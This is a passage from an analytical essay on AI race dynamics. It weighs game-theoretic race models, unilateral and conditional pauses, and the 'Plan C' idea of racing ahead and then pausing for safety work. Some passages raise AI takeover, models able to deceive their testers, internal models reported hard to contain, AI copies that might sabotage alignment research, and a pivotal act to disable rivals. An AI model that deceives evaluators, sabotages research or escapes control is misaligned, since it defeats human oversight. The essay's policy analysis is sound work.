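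They think these scores make racing look too safe. Solving alignment would remove only one of the catastrophes they consider plausible, a takeover by misaligned AI. Whoever controlled an obedient AGI could still use it to seize power, and a country that expected to lose the race might start a war to avoid losing. AI that could find hidden nuclear submarines might make a first strike tempting. Rapid change could also break down institutions or lead people to hand over control to AI gradually. Societies protect themselves against such dangers partly through laws and treaties, which take time even with very capable AI.

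Winning the race may also be worth less than it seems. The first country to build AGI might need a very long lead to dominate the others, and a country slightly behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Rapid self-improvement might create a long enough lead, but it would also make losing control of the AI more likely. The authors therefore lower the score for racing together from 2 to 1, and for racing alone from 4 to 3.

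Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer the claim that alignment research needs the most advanced models by pointing out that much safety research tries to find out when a system is too dangerous to build or release. The results are useful only if somebody can then stop, and a developer that must keep up with its rivals often can't. Racing also shortens the time for research on each generation of models, by half if it doubles the speed of progress, and gives companies more reason to move people and computers to capabilities work. The argument applies most directly to careful developers, because one that joins the race for the sake of its safety research could end up with better models to study but less time to study them and less freedom to act on what it finds.

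Under the revised scores, racing is still never the worse choice. If the other country holds back, racing and holding back both earn 3 points. If it races, racing earns 1 and holding back earns 0. The case for holding back therefore depends on two further claims, that cooperation has extra benefits and that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Suppose the extra benefits raise each country's score to 4 when both hold back. Holding back is then the better choice if the other country is more likely than not to do the same, and racing would make the other country less likely to hold back.

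The paper takes no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race, because it considers such certainty unrealistic. That is reasonable when the rival is China, since there is little evidence that China is racing to superintelligence. It is less reassuring for a company whose competitors are plainly racing already, though several of those competitors' leaders say they would accept limits that applied to everyone.

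The authors consider deterrence and cooperation as alternatives. Countries could threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. This might delay superintelligence, but it could also lead to war, and would become less effective as developers learned to build powerful AI without huge data centres. The authors put more hope in international agreements with inspections and serious penalties for cheating, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War.

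### Can a careful newcomer lower the risk?

In the race models of Armstrong, Gan and their colleagues, no developer is more conscientious than the rest, which is a gap that matters here. Adding such a developer to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* is fairly easy. With two teams, enmity at 1, μ at 1 and no knowledge of anybody's skill, each team chooses a care level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. A third team of the same kind raises it to 67%. If the third team instead refuses to take any risk, it wins only about 4% of the time, and its rivals respond to the extra competition by becoming slightly less careful. The chance of disaster is then 49.9%, much lower than with a third ordinary team but almost the same as if the careful team had stayed out.

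Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one kind of newcomer, a cautious public project, which they find can improve outcomes in some circumstances. A government could design it to put safety before speed, and it could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private companies to be more careful. Unlike Anthropic, it wouldn't need to win customers to survive, and its rivals would have less reason to doubt that it will stay cautious. A private company would have to make its promises of caution equally believable, for example by letting outsiders enforce them.

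None of these models includes everything that Amodei says a careful company can do. Anthropic might invent a safety method that its rivals copy, or help pass a law that slows everyone down. The law could matter far more than the company's own caution. In Gan's model, going from two racing labs to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, while a common rule for all three lowers it to 5.8%. If the rule had no chance of being adopted otherwise, a third lab that was no safer than the others would have to give it about a one-in-three chance to offset the risk the lab added by joining.

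## Stopping alone, with or without conditions

A careful company that wants a common rule could also try to get one by leaving the race. In the boldest version, a frontier AI company closes and tells the world that it doesn't know how to make powerful AI safe and doesn't want to build the thing that kills everybody.

People who favour a shutdown hope it would jolt governments. Politicians have heard AI executives warn of extinction while raising money and training bigger models, but they have never seen a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars give up its business because it believed the warnings. A shutdown might also change what rivals do. Several AI companies have said they might like to slow down but can't, because the others would carry on recklessly. If one of them stopped, the rest would have some evidence that a joint slowdown was possible, and a weaker excuse for not trying.

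Supporters admit that one company closing probably wouldn't produce good laws or make everyone else stop. They think it has better odds than racing while doing some safety research on the side. If a company can't slow down today because of competition, it is hard to see why it could later, when the models are more dangerous.

A closure would also be harder to dismiss than another essay. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander describes cynics who dismiss the companies' warnings as hype, or as a way to get rules that only a few large companies can meet. He thinks these stories are clearly false, but they make the warnings easier to ignore. A company that had closed could gain nothing from hype or favourable rules. But if a struggling company closed, people would think the business had failed and was giving a noble excuse, so a closure would probably persuade people only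 if it were OpenAI or Anthropic that closed.

If the most careful company shut down, its safety research would end too. It could instead stop building stronger models and spend all its money on safety research and on getting others to coordinate, which would keep the research going until the money ran out. Its researchers could work on existing models and try to negotiate access to rivals' newer ones, though rivals might refuse. If Anthropic shut down, shareholders might sue, but the shutdown would probably be legal because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit.

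A more serious problem is that a company can close only once. Governments often take years to act, and by the time they were ready to write a law, the company would have no money, no models and few staff left to help them. It also couldn't respond if closing didn't have the effect it wanted.

Anthropic rejects even slowing down alone, a much smaller step. In June, The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported its warning that doing so could backfire. *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a reply to the company, calls this reasoning "fundamentally wrong" because it ignores how a pause might change what other people do. Anthropic does treat its rivals' behaviour as fixed here, which is odd for a company that justifies its place at the frontier by its influence on them.

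### Alexander's case against SURA

Alexander set out the opposing case in *Against SURA*, in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz quotes his definition of SURA (Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness) as the view that stopping alone is the only ethical course, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". Under SURA, a company that takes alignment seriously has to stop whether or not its rivals will. Employees who take it seriously should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors. A country that does so should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects China to go on racing.

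Alexander would prefer a general pause. Failing that, he would like the more careful companies to agree on one among themselves. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue he published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in March, makes fun of people who can't tell a joint pause from a unilateral one. The supporter of a pause keeps explaining that America and China would both stop training new models while people went on using the existing ones, and the opponent keeps answering that China would race ahead.

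His objection to SURA starts from his view that a global pause probably won't happen. He therefore thinks that in a large share of the futures that turn out well, there is no pause, and the more careful companies stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safe. A global pause needs public alarm, educated politicians and technology for checking that everyone has stopped, while this fallback needs companies full of people who take alignment seriously. If those people quit, or if their companies close, other companies will build superintelligence without them. He thinks stopping alone also hurts the chances of a global pause.

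A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supposes that things have an 80% chance of going well if your company builds superintelligence and a 60% chance if anyone else does. The commenter writes that stopping alone is then a bad bet.

Stopping alone is a bad bet if it has no effect on anyone else. We also assume that your company has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, and that a general pause would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%. Things then go well about 67% of the time if you keep racing, and 60% of the time if you stop for good and nobody follows. So stopping is worthwhile if it creates at least a 19% chance of a general pause that wouldn't otherwise happen. If your company were certain to win the race, stopping would need to create a 57% chance.

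A pessimist would need a much smaller chance of a general pause to justify closing a company. If your company would succeed only 10% of the time and its rivals 5%, less than a 2% chance would be enough. So Alexander is right that people who think alignment is close to hopeless have much better reason to support SURA. But an optimist could support it too, if a company's departure made the race less frantic. If the remaining companies' odds of success rose from 60% to 67%, stopping would not lower the overall odds even if none of them followed. Gan's model gives this some support, because one lab's near-stop lowered the risk while the others kept racing, but Gan assumed that all the labs were equally careful.

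Alexander worries that if the United States slowed down without an agreement and China didn't, the American lead would shrink. American companies would then have less room to slow down later, when the models were more dangerous and a pause might do more good.

### Does stopping hurt the fallback?

Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause may well not happen and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that SURA would damage the fallback if everyone it addresses obeyed. But he doubts that we can infer much from this about the next person who resigns or the next company that slows down. He expects reasonable versions of stopping to improve the odds even in the fallback, though he isn't certain.

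Alexander and Mowshowitz are partly answering different questions. Alexander is judging a rule that would leave the careful companies with no careful people, while Mowshowitz is judging a few more departures from companies that still employ many of them. The tenth resignation from an alignment team could do much more damage than the first, and would probably attract less attention.

Mowshowitz also thinks it is obvious that people who quit AI companies while raising the alarm get results. Jacob Coxon's resignation is good evidence that they get attention. But Coxon persuaded people partly because Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks confirmed what he said while still working at Anthropic. If they had followed SURA and left a year earlier, reporters would have had nobody senior inside the company to ask. Coxon's case supports Mowshowitz's view that those who leave and those who stay can complement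 each other, and counts somewhat against a rule that everyone should leave.

It is much less clear how rivals would react if a whole company stopped, because no frontier company has tried it. The nearest test is Dario Amodei's public call to slow down, published on a Saturday morning in September. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips they all use, had opposed the idea two days earlier, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took it up. The speed of the response suggests that the companies watch one another closely and that none wanted to look like the reckless one. But Amodei was asking for a rule for everybody while his own company kept training. His rivals gave up very little by agreeing, so their response doesn't show that they would sacrifice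 revenue to match a real stop.

It may also matter whether the company that stops is ahead. *pause from behind losing heroically* describes a race between two developers in which the winner either gains control of the world or loses control of its AI, which then kills everyone. Pausing longer to work on safety reduces the danger. Under certain conditions, the developer that is behind does best to pause, because it was likely to lose anyway and its pause lets the leader take more time without being overtaken. This helps only if the leader uses that time for safety and the loser finds the leader's victory tolerable.

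This makes it hard for anyone hoping to persuade a company to stop to choose which one. A company at the back would give up the least and leave the leader more room, but the public would barely notice. A leader's closure would get the most attention, but it would also give another company the lead.

### Irving's version: pause first, then see who follows

Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea and admitted it deep in his own post. Irving is chief scientist at Resolution, an AI safety organisation, and has worked at several AI companies and at AISI, the British government's AI safety body. He isn't especially pessimistic about alignment. In gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) of an August debate, he strongly disagrees when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, suggests that current institutions couldn't align superintelligence. So Irving's support for a pause doesn't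 depend on thinking the fallback is hopeless.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause that one company begins alone and ends if others don't join. It would work roughly like this:

1. A frontier company announces that it has stopped capability research. It may stop only its frontier training runs, or also the small experiments meant to make later models more capable.
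2. It defines the pause for itself, using its existing teams and projects. It invites other companies and governments to help strengthen the definition over time, so that the definition gradually fits what they could do as well.
3. The people who were making models more capable move to alignment research and to products.
4. If the pause leads others to pause, it continues. If it doesn't, training starts again.

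Pausing pretraining while other research continues may delay dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the pause. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but continued other research. Amodei calls this delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay to dangerous capabilities is two or three days according to the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is so short because researchers can use the six weeks to find better methods and then train a better model in January.

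Lifland expects more from a waiting period in which a company may not use a new model for AI research. He estimates that if companies kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period when AI is taking over their research, full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks. These estimates come from one group and have wide uncertainty, but they suggest that a pause limited to large training runs might lose a company some sales without giving the world much more time. A stricter pause that also stops small experiments looks much better.

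Letting a company write its own definition makes it easier to start, since nobody has to negotiate, but also easier to cheat. When Anthropic announced its delay, one commenter asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and was about to spend the time on the next stage of training anyway. The move to products creates a similar problem, because an engineer who makes a model better at writing customers' software is probably also making it better at AI research. Outside evaluators could check for this, but they would need to know what the company had originally planned as well as what it was doing during the pause.

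The third and fourth steps deal with most of Alexander's objections, because the company keeps its staff, customers and safety research and has a plan in case the race continues. Under the fallback, the company therefore loses some of its lead but survives.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that halting and then resuming in a worse position looks like a blunder. It would be one if nothing useful happened during the pause. Suppose, in the example above, that a failed pause cuts the company's chance of finishing first from one in three to one in four. The overall chance of things going well falls from about 67% to 65%. The pause is worth trying if it has at least a 6% chance of leading to a general pause, compared with the 19% needed for a permanent stop. If the staff who moved to alignment could raise the chance of things going well when the company finishes first from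 80% to 87%, even a failed pause would not lower the overall chance, though such an improvement is a lot to expect from a few months.

Such a pause is easier for a company with a long lead. CA23 argues that Anthropic is likely to end up with less than a month of lead, so even a short pause could leave it behind. But a company with so short a lead has less to lose by pausing, since it would have had little time for safety work before its rivals caught up.

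### Why promising to pause isn't simply easier

Instead of pausing alone, a company could promise to pause if the others did. Irving doesn't think such a promise is easier to get, even though any company willing to stop alone should also be willing to stop with others. A company that pauses now only has to decide about its own work, but one that makes a conditional promise has to act later on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond. In his experience, companies don't tend to act on evidence like that.

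Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each promise to pause if the other does. Both can keep training for years without breaking their promise, since neither has paused. If OpenAI then delays a training run, Anthropic has to work out whether this is the promised pause, a shortage of chips or an ordinary gap between models. Its managers have a strong incentive to choose an explanation that lets them keep training, and they may honestly believe it.

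Irving's own proposal doesn't entirely avoid this difficulty, because the company still has to decide whether the others have followed before it resumes. But when the evidence is unclear, a company that has already paused stays paused, at least for a while, instead of training on as it would if it had only made a promise. The public can also see that it has paused. A fixed deadline would make it easier to decide whether to resume. The company could pause for three months and extend the pause only if a named rival had let the same evaluators confirm that it had stopped too.

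*Coordinated Pausing* proposes using tests for dangerous capabilities in frontier models to decide when developers should pause. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research, and the other developers pause related work once notified. They resume only when they have met certain safety thresholds. A failed test is easier to recognise than a change in a rival's intentions, but the developers have to agree on the tests beforehand. In the simplest version, pausing is voluntary and relies on public pressure.

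*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies a condition to employees instead, through a public pledge to stop work only if enough others do. Researchers would be asked in a survey whether they would sign any version of it. Researchers who quit alone may give up their jobs without achieving anything, and careful people may leave one by one while their colleagues carry on. A threshold avoids both problems. The organisers would only have to count signatures, which is much simpler than interpreting a company's training schedule. But the pledge might never reach its threshold at the least careful company, where a stoppage would be most useful.

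But conditions make a stop harder to explain to the public, and they give a reluctant company more details to manipulate.

For countries, Lifland favours something close to Irving's plan. He thinks the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the offer is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing. He thinks a purely domestic slowdown wouldn't be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. This isn't SURA as Alexander defines it, because it includes a plan for what to do if China keeps going.

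Governments have tried stopping nuclear tests on their own. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans kept testing, and the Soviet Union started again in February 1987.

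Kennedy's pledge came after years of negotiation, so the treaty wasn't due to the pledge alone. Gorbachev's attempt failed, but the Soviet Union survived it with its nuclear arsenal intact, which is roughly what Irving would expect of a pause that nobody joined. But the Soviet Union still had thousands of working weapons to deter an attack after eighteen months without tests, while a company that missed that much AI research might lose its influence.

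Atmospheric tests were also easy to detect from abroad because they spread radioactive fallout. Large training runs need big data centres, but it is much harder to tell from outside what the computers are doing.

### Surrender or a second militia

Much of the later argument has been about comparisons. Alexander complained that his critics had jumped from bargaining hard for a joint pause to demanding that the better side "unilaterally surrender" if the bargaining failed. He made this point by comparing the situation to elections, Ukraine and nuclear weapons. Pace also quotes his comparison with Twitter, which Alexander hates but won't leave to its worst users. Alexander says that none of these comparisons is perfect.

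The election example depends on somebody taking office on a fixed date. If a good candidate withdraws, someone else will still take office on that date. Superintelligence has no such date, so one developer's withdrawal could delay it or make a joint delay more likely. Elections also differ in that voters can usually remove a bad government at the next one.

The comparison with Ukraine works only if a careful company's AI is much less dangerous to the public than its rivals' AI, since Ukraine's army doesn't threaten the people it defends. Someone who thinks the careful company has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and its rivals a 40% chance might still support it, but with far less confidence than most people have about defending Ukraine.

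Nuclear weapons can protect a country without being fired, because enemies fear retaliation. Giving them up while rivals keep theirs may therefore be dangerous. Much of the danger of superintelligence comes just from building and running it, so a company can't safely hold one in reserve as a deterrent. The nuclear comparison still fits a country that fears a rival's superintelligence and thinks only one of its own could protect it.

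Twitter is the weakest comparison. One more honest person posting there slightly improves the site and does almost no harm. A careful AI company is like that person only if it doesn't speed up the race, and even Amodei doesn't claim that it doesn't.

Pace's second militia is arming to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, but the government has already stopped the cartels, so the militia no longer has that excuse. In all of Alexander's examples, the opponent is still there. Pace's example is therefore a good argument against letting a careful company keep building superintelligence after its rivals have stopped, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the company should stop before they do.

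Pace adds a version with nuclear weapons, in which firing more than 100 would cause human extinction. One country is secretly building enough to threaten everybody with extinction and take power. Another country responds by building its own stockpile, to take power first and then disarm its rival. This removes the main weakness of Alexander's nuclear example, because here the supposed rescuer has to be able to kill everyone. But Pace again asks how to treat the second country after somebody else has dealt with the first.

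Another of his examples is closer to the choice an AI researcher faces. A new social network called TwitBook is so addictive that users are dying, and the deaths may eventually bring humanity close to extinction. Some people are building an equally deadly competitor, FaceSpace. Once the whole world is using it, they plan to make it safe or persuade everyone to give up social media. Pace asks whether he should join FaceSpace or condemn it too. No government has stopped TwitBook, so FaceSpace's founders can still argue that it would continue without them. Most people would condemn them anyway, because FaceSpace does the same harm until its founders keep a promise that they may never be able to keep.

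The story depends on FaceSpace being exactly as deadly as TwitBook, and on users having to join before anyone can make it safe. Anthropic would reply that it makes each model safer before releasing it, and has already improved some of its rivals' practices. Pace could answer that this applies to today's models, and that nobody yet knows how to do the same for superintelligence. They would then be back to disagreeing about how much safer a careful company's superintelligence would be, which none of the comparisons can settle.

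Vitalik Buterin objects that each side can believe it is the good one. He supports this with a phrase from Alexander, who once called violence a "symmetric weapon", meaning that it is as useful to bad people as to good ones. The objection applies to every comparison that puts the reader on the good side, including the one with Ukraine, because any company that races can believe it is in Ukraine's position.

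None of Alexander's comparisons fits a conditional pause very well, and a ceasefire offer is closer. A country that offers a ceasefire hasn't surrendered, because it keeps its army and can fight on if the enemy attacks. Before making the offer, its generals would want to know how much ground they could lose before they noticed a breach. AI companies can see much less of what happens in one another's data centres than soldiers can see across a front line, so a company planning to pause would be wise to press for outside evaluators at its rivals before it stops.

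## Building a lead in order to spend it on safety

A company could also put off stopping until it is well ahead. Under this plan, careful developers build powerful AI as fast as they can, pause when it is about to become dangerous, and work on making it safe until their rivals catch up. Most arguments for careful developers joining the race only justify staying near the front, but this one justifies going faster, because each extra week of lead allows another week of pause.

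The fallback that Scott Alexander wants to protect is a version of this, which he calls "Plan C". As Mowshowitz explains, Alexander's Plan A covers efforts to get a global pause and Plan C covers everything people might do without one. Vitalik Buterin, who opposes the plan, sets it out in four stages:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race, and widen their lead over those that don't.
2. Just before AI becomes superintelligent in a really dangerous way, they agree on a pause among themselves. There may be only one such company.
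3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before the other companies catch up.

CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company is already following a similar strategy. On this account, Anthropic is racing to "the most capable AI it thinks it can control" and will then pause to use up its lead on alignment research. After that, it will let AI improve itself the rest of the way and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single action big enough to end the danger from everyone else's AI. Amodei denies that his strategy is to rush to be first.

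### Trading early months for late ones

Suppose racing brings dangerous AI six months closer and gives the careful developer a three-month lead. The world loses six months of ordinary preparation and gains three months of research on the dangerous system itself. The trade is worthwhile only if a month of that late research is worth more than two months of ordinary preparation. If the lead is only one month, that month of research must be worth more than six months of ordinary preparation.

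Late months may well be more useful, at least for laboratory research. If studying the models of 2023 was like experimenting on bacteria, as Amodei thinks, a month with a nearly dangerous model could teach researchers more than a year with an old one. But the early months are also useful to governments and outside researchers, who can do little with the late ones because only the company has the model.

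A developer can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rivals, which doesn't bring AGI any closer. Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports while it seeks a safety agreement with China. But keeping the controls gives China a reason to suspect that the safety talks are part of the race.

Decker (2026) makes the economic argument for a lead in *Three Points About AI Safety*. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though he says his views are independent of it. He thinks companies can lower the risk through expensive steps, such as more monitoring during training or a delay whenever something looks risky, but they can afford these only if they have some market power and a lead over their competitors. He expects that if the leaders paused now, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He is probably right that a company with a close rival can't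 be very cautious. But a company with a lead could still use it to increase profits instead of safety.

### How large the leads are

The pause can last only as long as the lead. A rival following the same path three months behind will reach the dangerous point three months after the leader does, however fast both are moving by then.

In November 2026, the best public model had hardly any lead over the second best. *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gives both companies a model score of 174.

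Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days after closed models they reach the same scores. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. In September a Mozilla report had put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings* (Tom's Hardware).

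Such figures depend on the test and on which developer has just released a model. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on an index run by the firm Artificial Analysis when it came out in October. Leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored 53, and only another Anthropic model, at 58, scored higher than Kimi.

But the plan depends on companies' unreleased models, about which there is much less evidence. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for Axios. According to Faisal's summary of her report (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question*, the sources described internal systems at both companies that were far more capable than anything either had released. So these companies' real lead over open-weight developers may be much longer than three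 months, unless the Chinese companies are also holding back strong models. The report gives no reason to think that Anthropic or OpenAI has a long lead over the other.

Amodei can see Anthropic's unreleased models and has strong reasons to learn about other companies' models. In his November essay, quoted by StanislavKrym, he wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month to use for safety work. These estimates are compatible, since Amodei was describing an upper limit.

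A careful company also tends to use up its lead as it goes. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The six-week training delay he announced in the same essay is nearly half as long as the gap Raschka found. These sacrifices may have been right, but a company following Plan C would want to save its lead for the end, so it has a reason to be less careful now.

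### Recognising the moment

If a company pauses too early, its model is too weak to help much with alignment research, and its lead runs out before it has produced useful results. If it waits too long, the model may already be able to deceive the people testing it.

Both mistakes are easier to avoid if AI improves gradually. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander assumed that big improvements, like those between numbered versions of GPT, would come months apart for about a year before they came days apart, if they ever did. In that case, a company would get several increasingly worrying models and have time to examine each one. If improvements started coming days apart without that year, the company could pass the danger point between two rounds of testing.

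A waiting period before a new model may be used for AI research could help, and Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a wait of that length would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He considers this helpful but wants a longer wait.

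Tests may not settle the matter even when there is time to run them. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He was discussing when governments should block a model, but a company deciding whether to pause has the same problem and also stands to lose money by pausing.

Some employees may think the time to use a lead for safety has already come. Faisal writes that Mills's sources described the most advanced models as increasingly hard, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control even in internal tests. Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training more powerful models. If the most worried of them are right, that time came when the two companies were roughly level.

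### Deciding to stop

When the pause comes, the company has the most valuable product it has ever made, and it has to stop improving it while its rivals get closer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, mentions that Anthropic boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion before it sold shares to the public. A pause of a few months could look very expensive to those shareholders.

Sincerity doesn't necessarily make it easier to stop. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Plan C is also difficult because the staff have spent years protecting the company's lead, believing the world is safer with their company in front. They would have to give up that lead deliberately, probably on the basis of a disputed test result. In Irving's experience, companies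 tend not to act on such ambiguous evidence.

The training delay is some evidence on the other side. Amodei says no security or safety incident prompted it, so Anthropic has shown that it can give up time voluntarily. But the delay covered only pretraining, and it had an end date.

### What a few months of research can finish

The timetable below uses invented numbers to illustrate how quickly a lead runs out. The company takes two weeks to confirm a worrying result and agree to stop, and needs two weeks at the end to prepare the release. Each attempt at a fix takes three weeks of retraining and a week of testing, and the company has enough computing power for only one attempt at a time.

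| Lead | Complete attempts at a fix |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0 |
| 13 weeks | 2 |
| 26 weeks | 5 |
| 52 weeks | 12 |

CA23's estimate of under a month leaves time for nothing, and a lead of about 93 days leaves time for two attempts.

Supporters hope that AI will do most of the safety research much faster than people could. Alexander suggested asking how much progress "10,000 copies of GPT-6 working for a subjective century" could make on the alignment problem, which is a more useful question than whether alignment is hard. Each copy would have to work 400 times as fast as a person to fit a century of work into three months, or 1,200 times as fast to fit it into one month.

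Some research can't go that fast, because training runs take time and people need to understand the results before they rely on them. If a programme would take people ten years and AI could do nine tenths of it instantly, the remaining tenth would still take them a year. The company also has to trust the copies, which might sabotage the research if they are copies of the model it is worried about. An older model would be easier to trust but probably slower and less capable.

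People who have thought hard about the problem disagree about how much time it needs. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which would come from a coordinated slowdown, not from one company's lead. Lifland expects the problem to take many years, even with AI speeding up the research. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the possibility that the world will need pauses of ten years or more, and asks whether Anthropic's culture is prepared for that. Mowshowitz is very uncertain. He thinks alignment under Plan C could be close to hopeless, or difficult but "super doable".

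Even Amodei's figure is longer than the lead he thinks American companies usually have over one another. A short pause could still be useful if the remaining problem were small and well understood, such as a fault that one more round of training would fix. A company that needed a new theory of how minds form goals would almost certainly run out of time.

### Keeping the lead, and using the result

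A company could lose its lead in an afternoon if someone stole its model. According to Saunders, hundreds of OpenAI's engineers could once have stolen its models, and the company that paused would have a far more valuable one to steal. Anthropic delayed its training run partly to improve the security around its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, aiming for a higher standard than it had in November.

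Ideas are even harder to guard, since researchers change jobs and talk to one another. The company could withhold its strongest model so that rivals couldn't train on its outputs, but it would then earn less during the pause.

The company also has to decide whether to tell anyone about the pause. Keeping it secret protects the lead but can't persuade others to join. If the company announces it, others might join, as Irving hopes, or a reckless rival might conclude that something very powerful is within reach. Outside evaluators would help, because they could check a secret pause without publishing the model's details.

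In the fourth stage, the company's safe superintelligence has to make unsafe ones much less dangerous, because a careless rival could still release one six weeks later. Amodei's hope that careful AI can defend against careless AI could come true if defenders had time to repair the world's software and prepare for biological attacks. Otherwise, the company would have to stop its rivals more forcefully, which is presumably why CA23 refers to a gamble on a pivotal act. A private company that used superintelligence to disable everyone else's AI projects would be taking enormous power, whatever its motives.

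All of this makes Plan C fragile. If six things have to go right, and each independently has an 80% chance, there is about a 26% chance that all six will. In practice they aren't independent, and a company that failed at one stage might still do some good. A plan with a 26% chance of success can still be the best one left if everything else has failed.

CA23 grants much of this. It concedes that lasting safety from AI is very hard to achieve and that this strategy is one of the very few fully laid-out plans for achieving it. It also accepts that Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned, in ordinary ways, than OpenAI's, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. It concedes too that people today aren't especially moral, which could give Anthropic a reason to want power for itself. The strategy might be the best one if the risk of misalignment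 is negligible.

That last concession is smaller than it looks. If misalignment were a negligible risk, there would be little reason to pause for alignment research, and the lead would mainly determine who controlled the most powerful AI. The point about human morality also applies to the people who run Anthropic.

### A weapon that works for anyone

Buterin, who claims only medium confidence in his views, thinks Plan C would be wrong as a way of dealing with other people even if it looked likely to work. He compares it to a tweet by an American technology entrepreneur about winning the AI race. He writes that the tweet is openly domineering and Plan C sounds wise and reluctant, but that in practice they are "basically the exact same thing". The reasoning in both is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should hurry to build it before the bad guys do.

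Alexander's phrase about symmetric weapons comes from his essay *Guided by the Beauty of our Weapons*, which recommends logical debate as an asymmetric weapon because, under good conditions, it works better for people who are right. Buterin objects that a lead in AI is a symmetric weapon, like violence.

Buterin also doubts that most conflicts have a good side and a bad side. He quotes a Chinese podcast about Bitcoin's "block size war", a dispute over how many transactions the network should handle at once. Both camps had sincere believers who had bet everything on being right. If ordinary conflicts are like that, he argues, imposing your own idea of justice on others starts to look much like selfishness. He thinks AI circles around San Francisco have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, which seems to mean planning for a few trusted people to win instead of looking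 for terms most people could accept.

Some companies may still be more careful than others. If one of them is much safer, the world might be better off if it had a long lead, even though the others say the same about themselves. But Buterin's objection helps to explain why the leads are so short. When several companies race to get ahead because each trusts only itself, they mostly cancel out one another's gains and bring the danger closer for everybody. The near tie between Anthropic and OpenAI is roughly what you'd expect if both reasoned this way, though ordinary commercial competition could also have produced it.

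### Alexander's answer

Alexander replied that he favours bargaining. In the passage Pace quotes, he accepts Buterin's point that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause among themselves, but he doesn't think the better side should surrender if that happens.

This is a fair answer to the charge that he prefers winning to negotiating, but it doesn't address the order of events. If a company waits for the talks to fail before it starts building a lead, it will be too late. It has to race during the talks, and the other side can see it racing. Preparing for Plan C can therefore make Plan A less likely.

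Alexander could answer that a company with no lead has little to bargain with. An offer to stop is indeed more persuasive when it comes from the company that would lose most by stopping. But the lead helps only if the company makes the offer while it is ahead, on terms its rivals can check. A promise that outside evaluators can verify is closer to an asymmetric weapon, because it adds little burden for a company that means to keep it and a great deal for one that doesn't.

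### Sharing the lead

Alexander's second choice, after a global pause, is a pause among the careful companies, which would help with the shortage of time. If Anthropic and OpenAI paused together, their lead over each other would no longer matter. If Google and the other American frontier companies joined them, the group could use its whole lead over the Chinese companies for safety. That lead is about three months by Raschka's figure for Kimi and at most six to twelve months by Amodei's. This is several times what CA23 expects Anthropic to have alone, but less than the year or two Amodei would like and far less than Lifland thinks is necessary.

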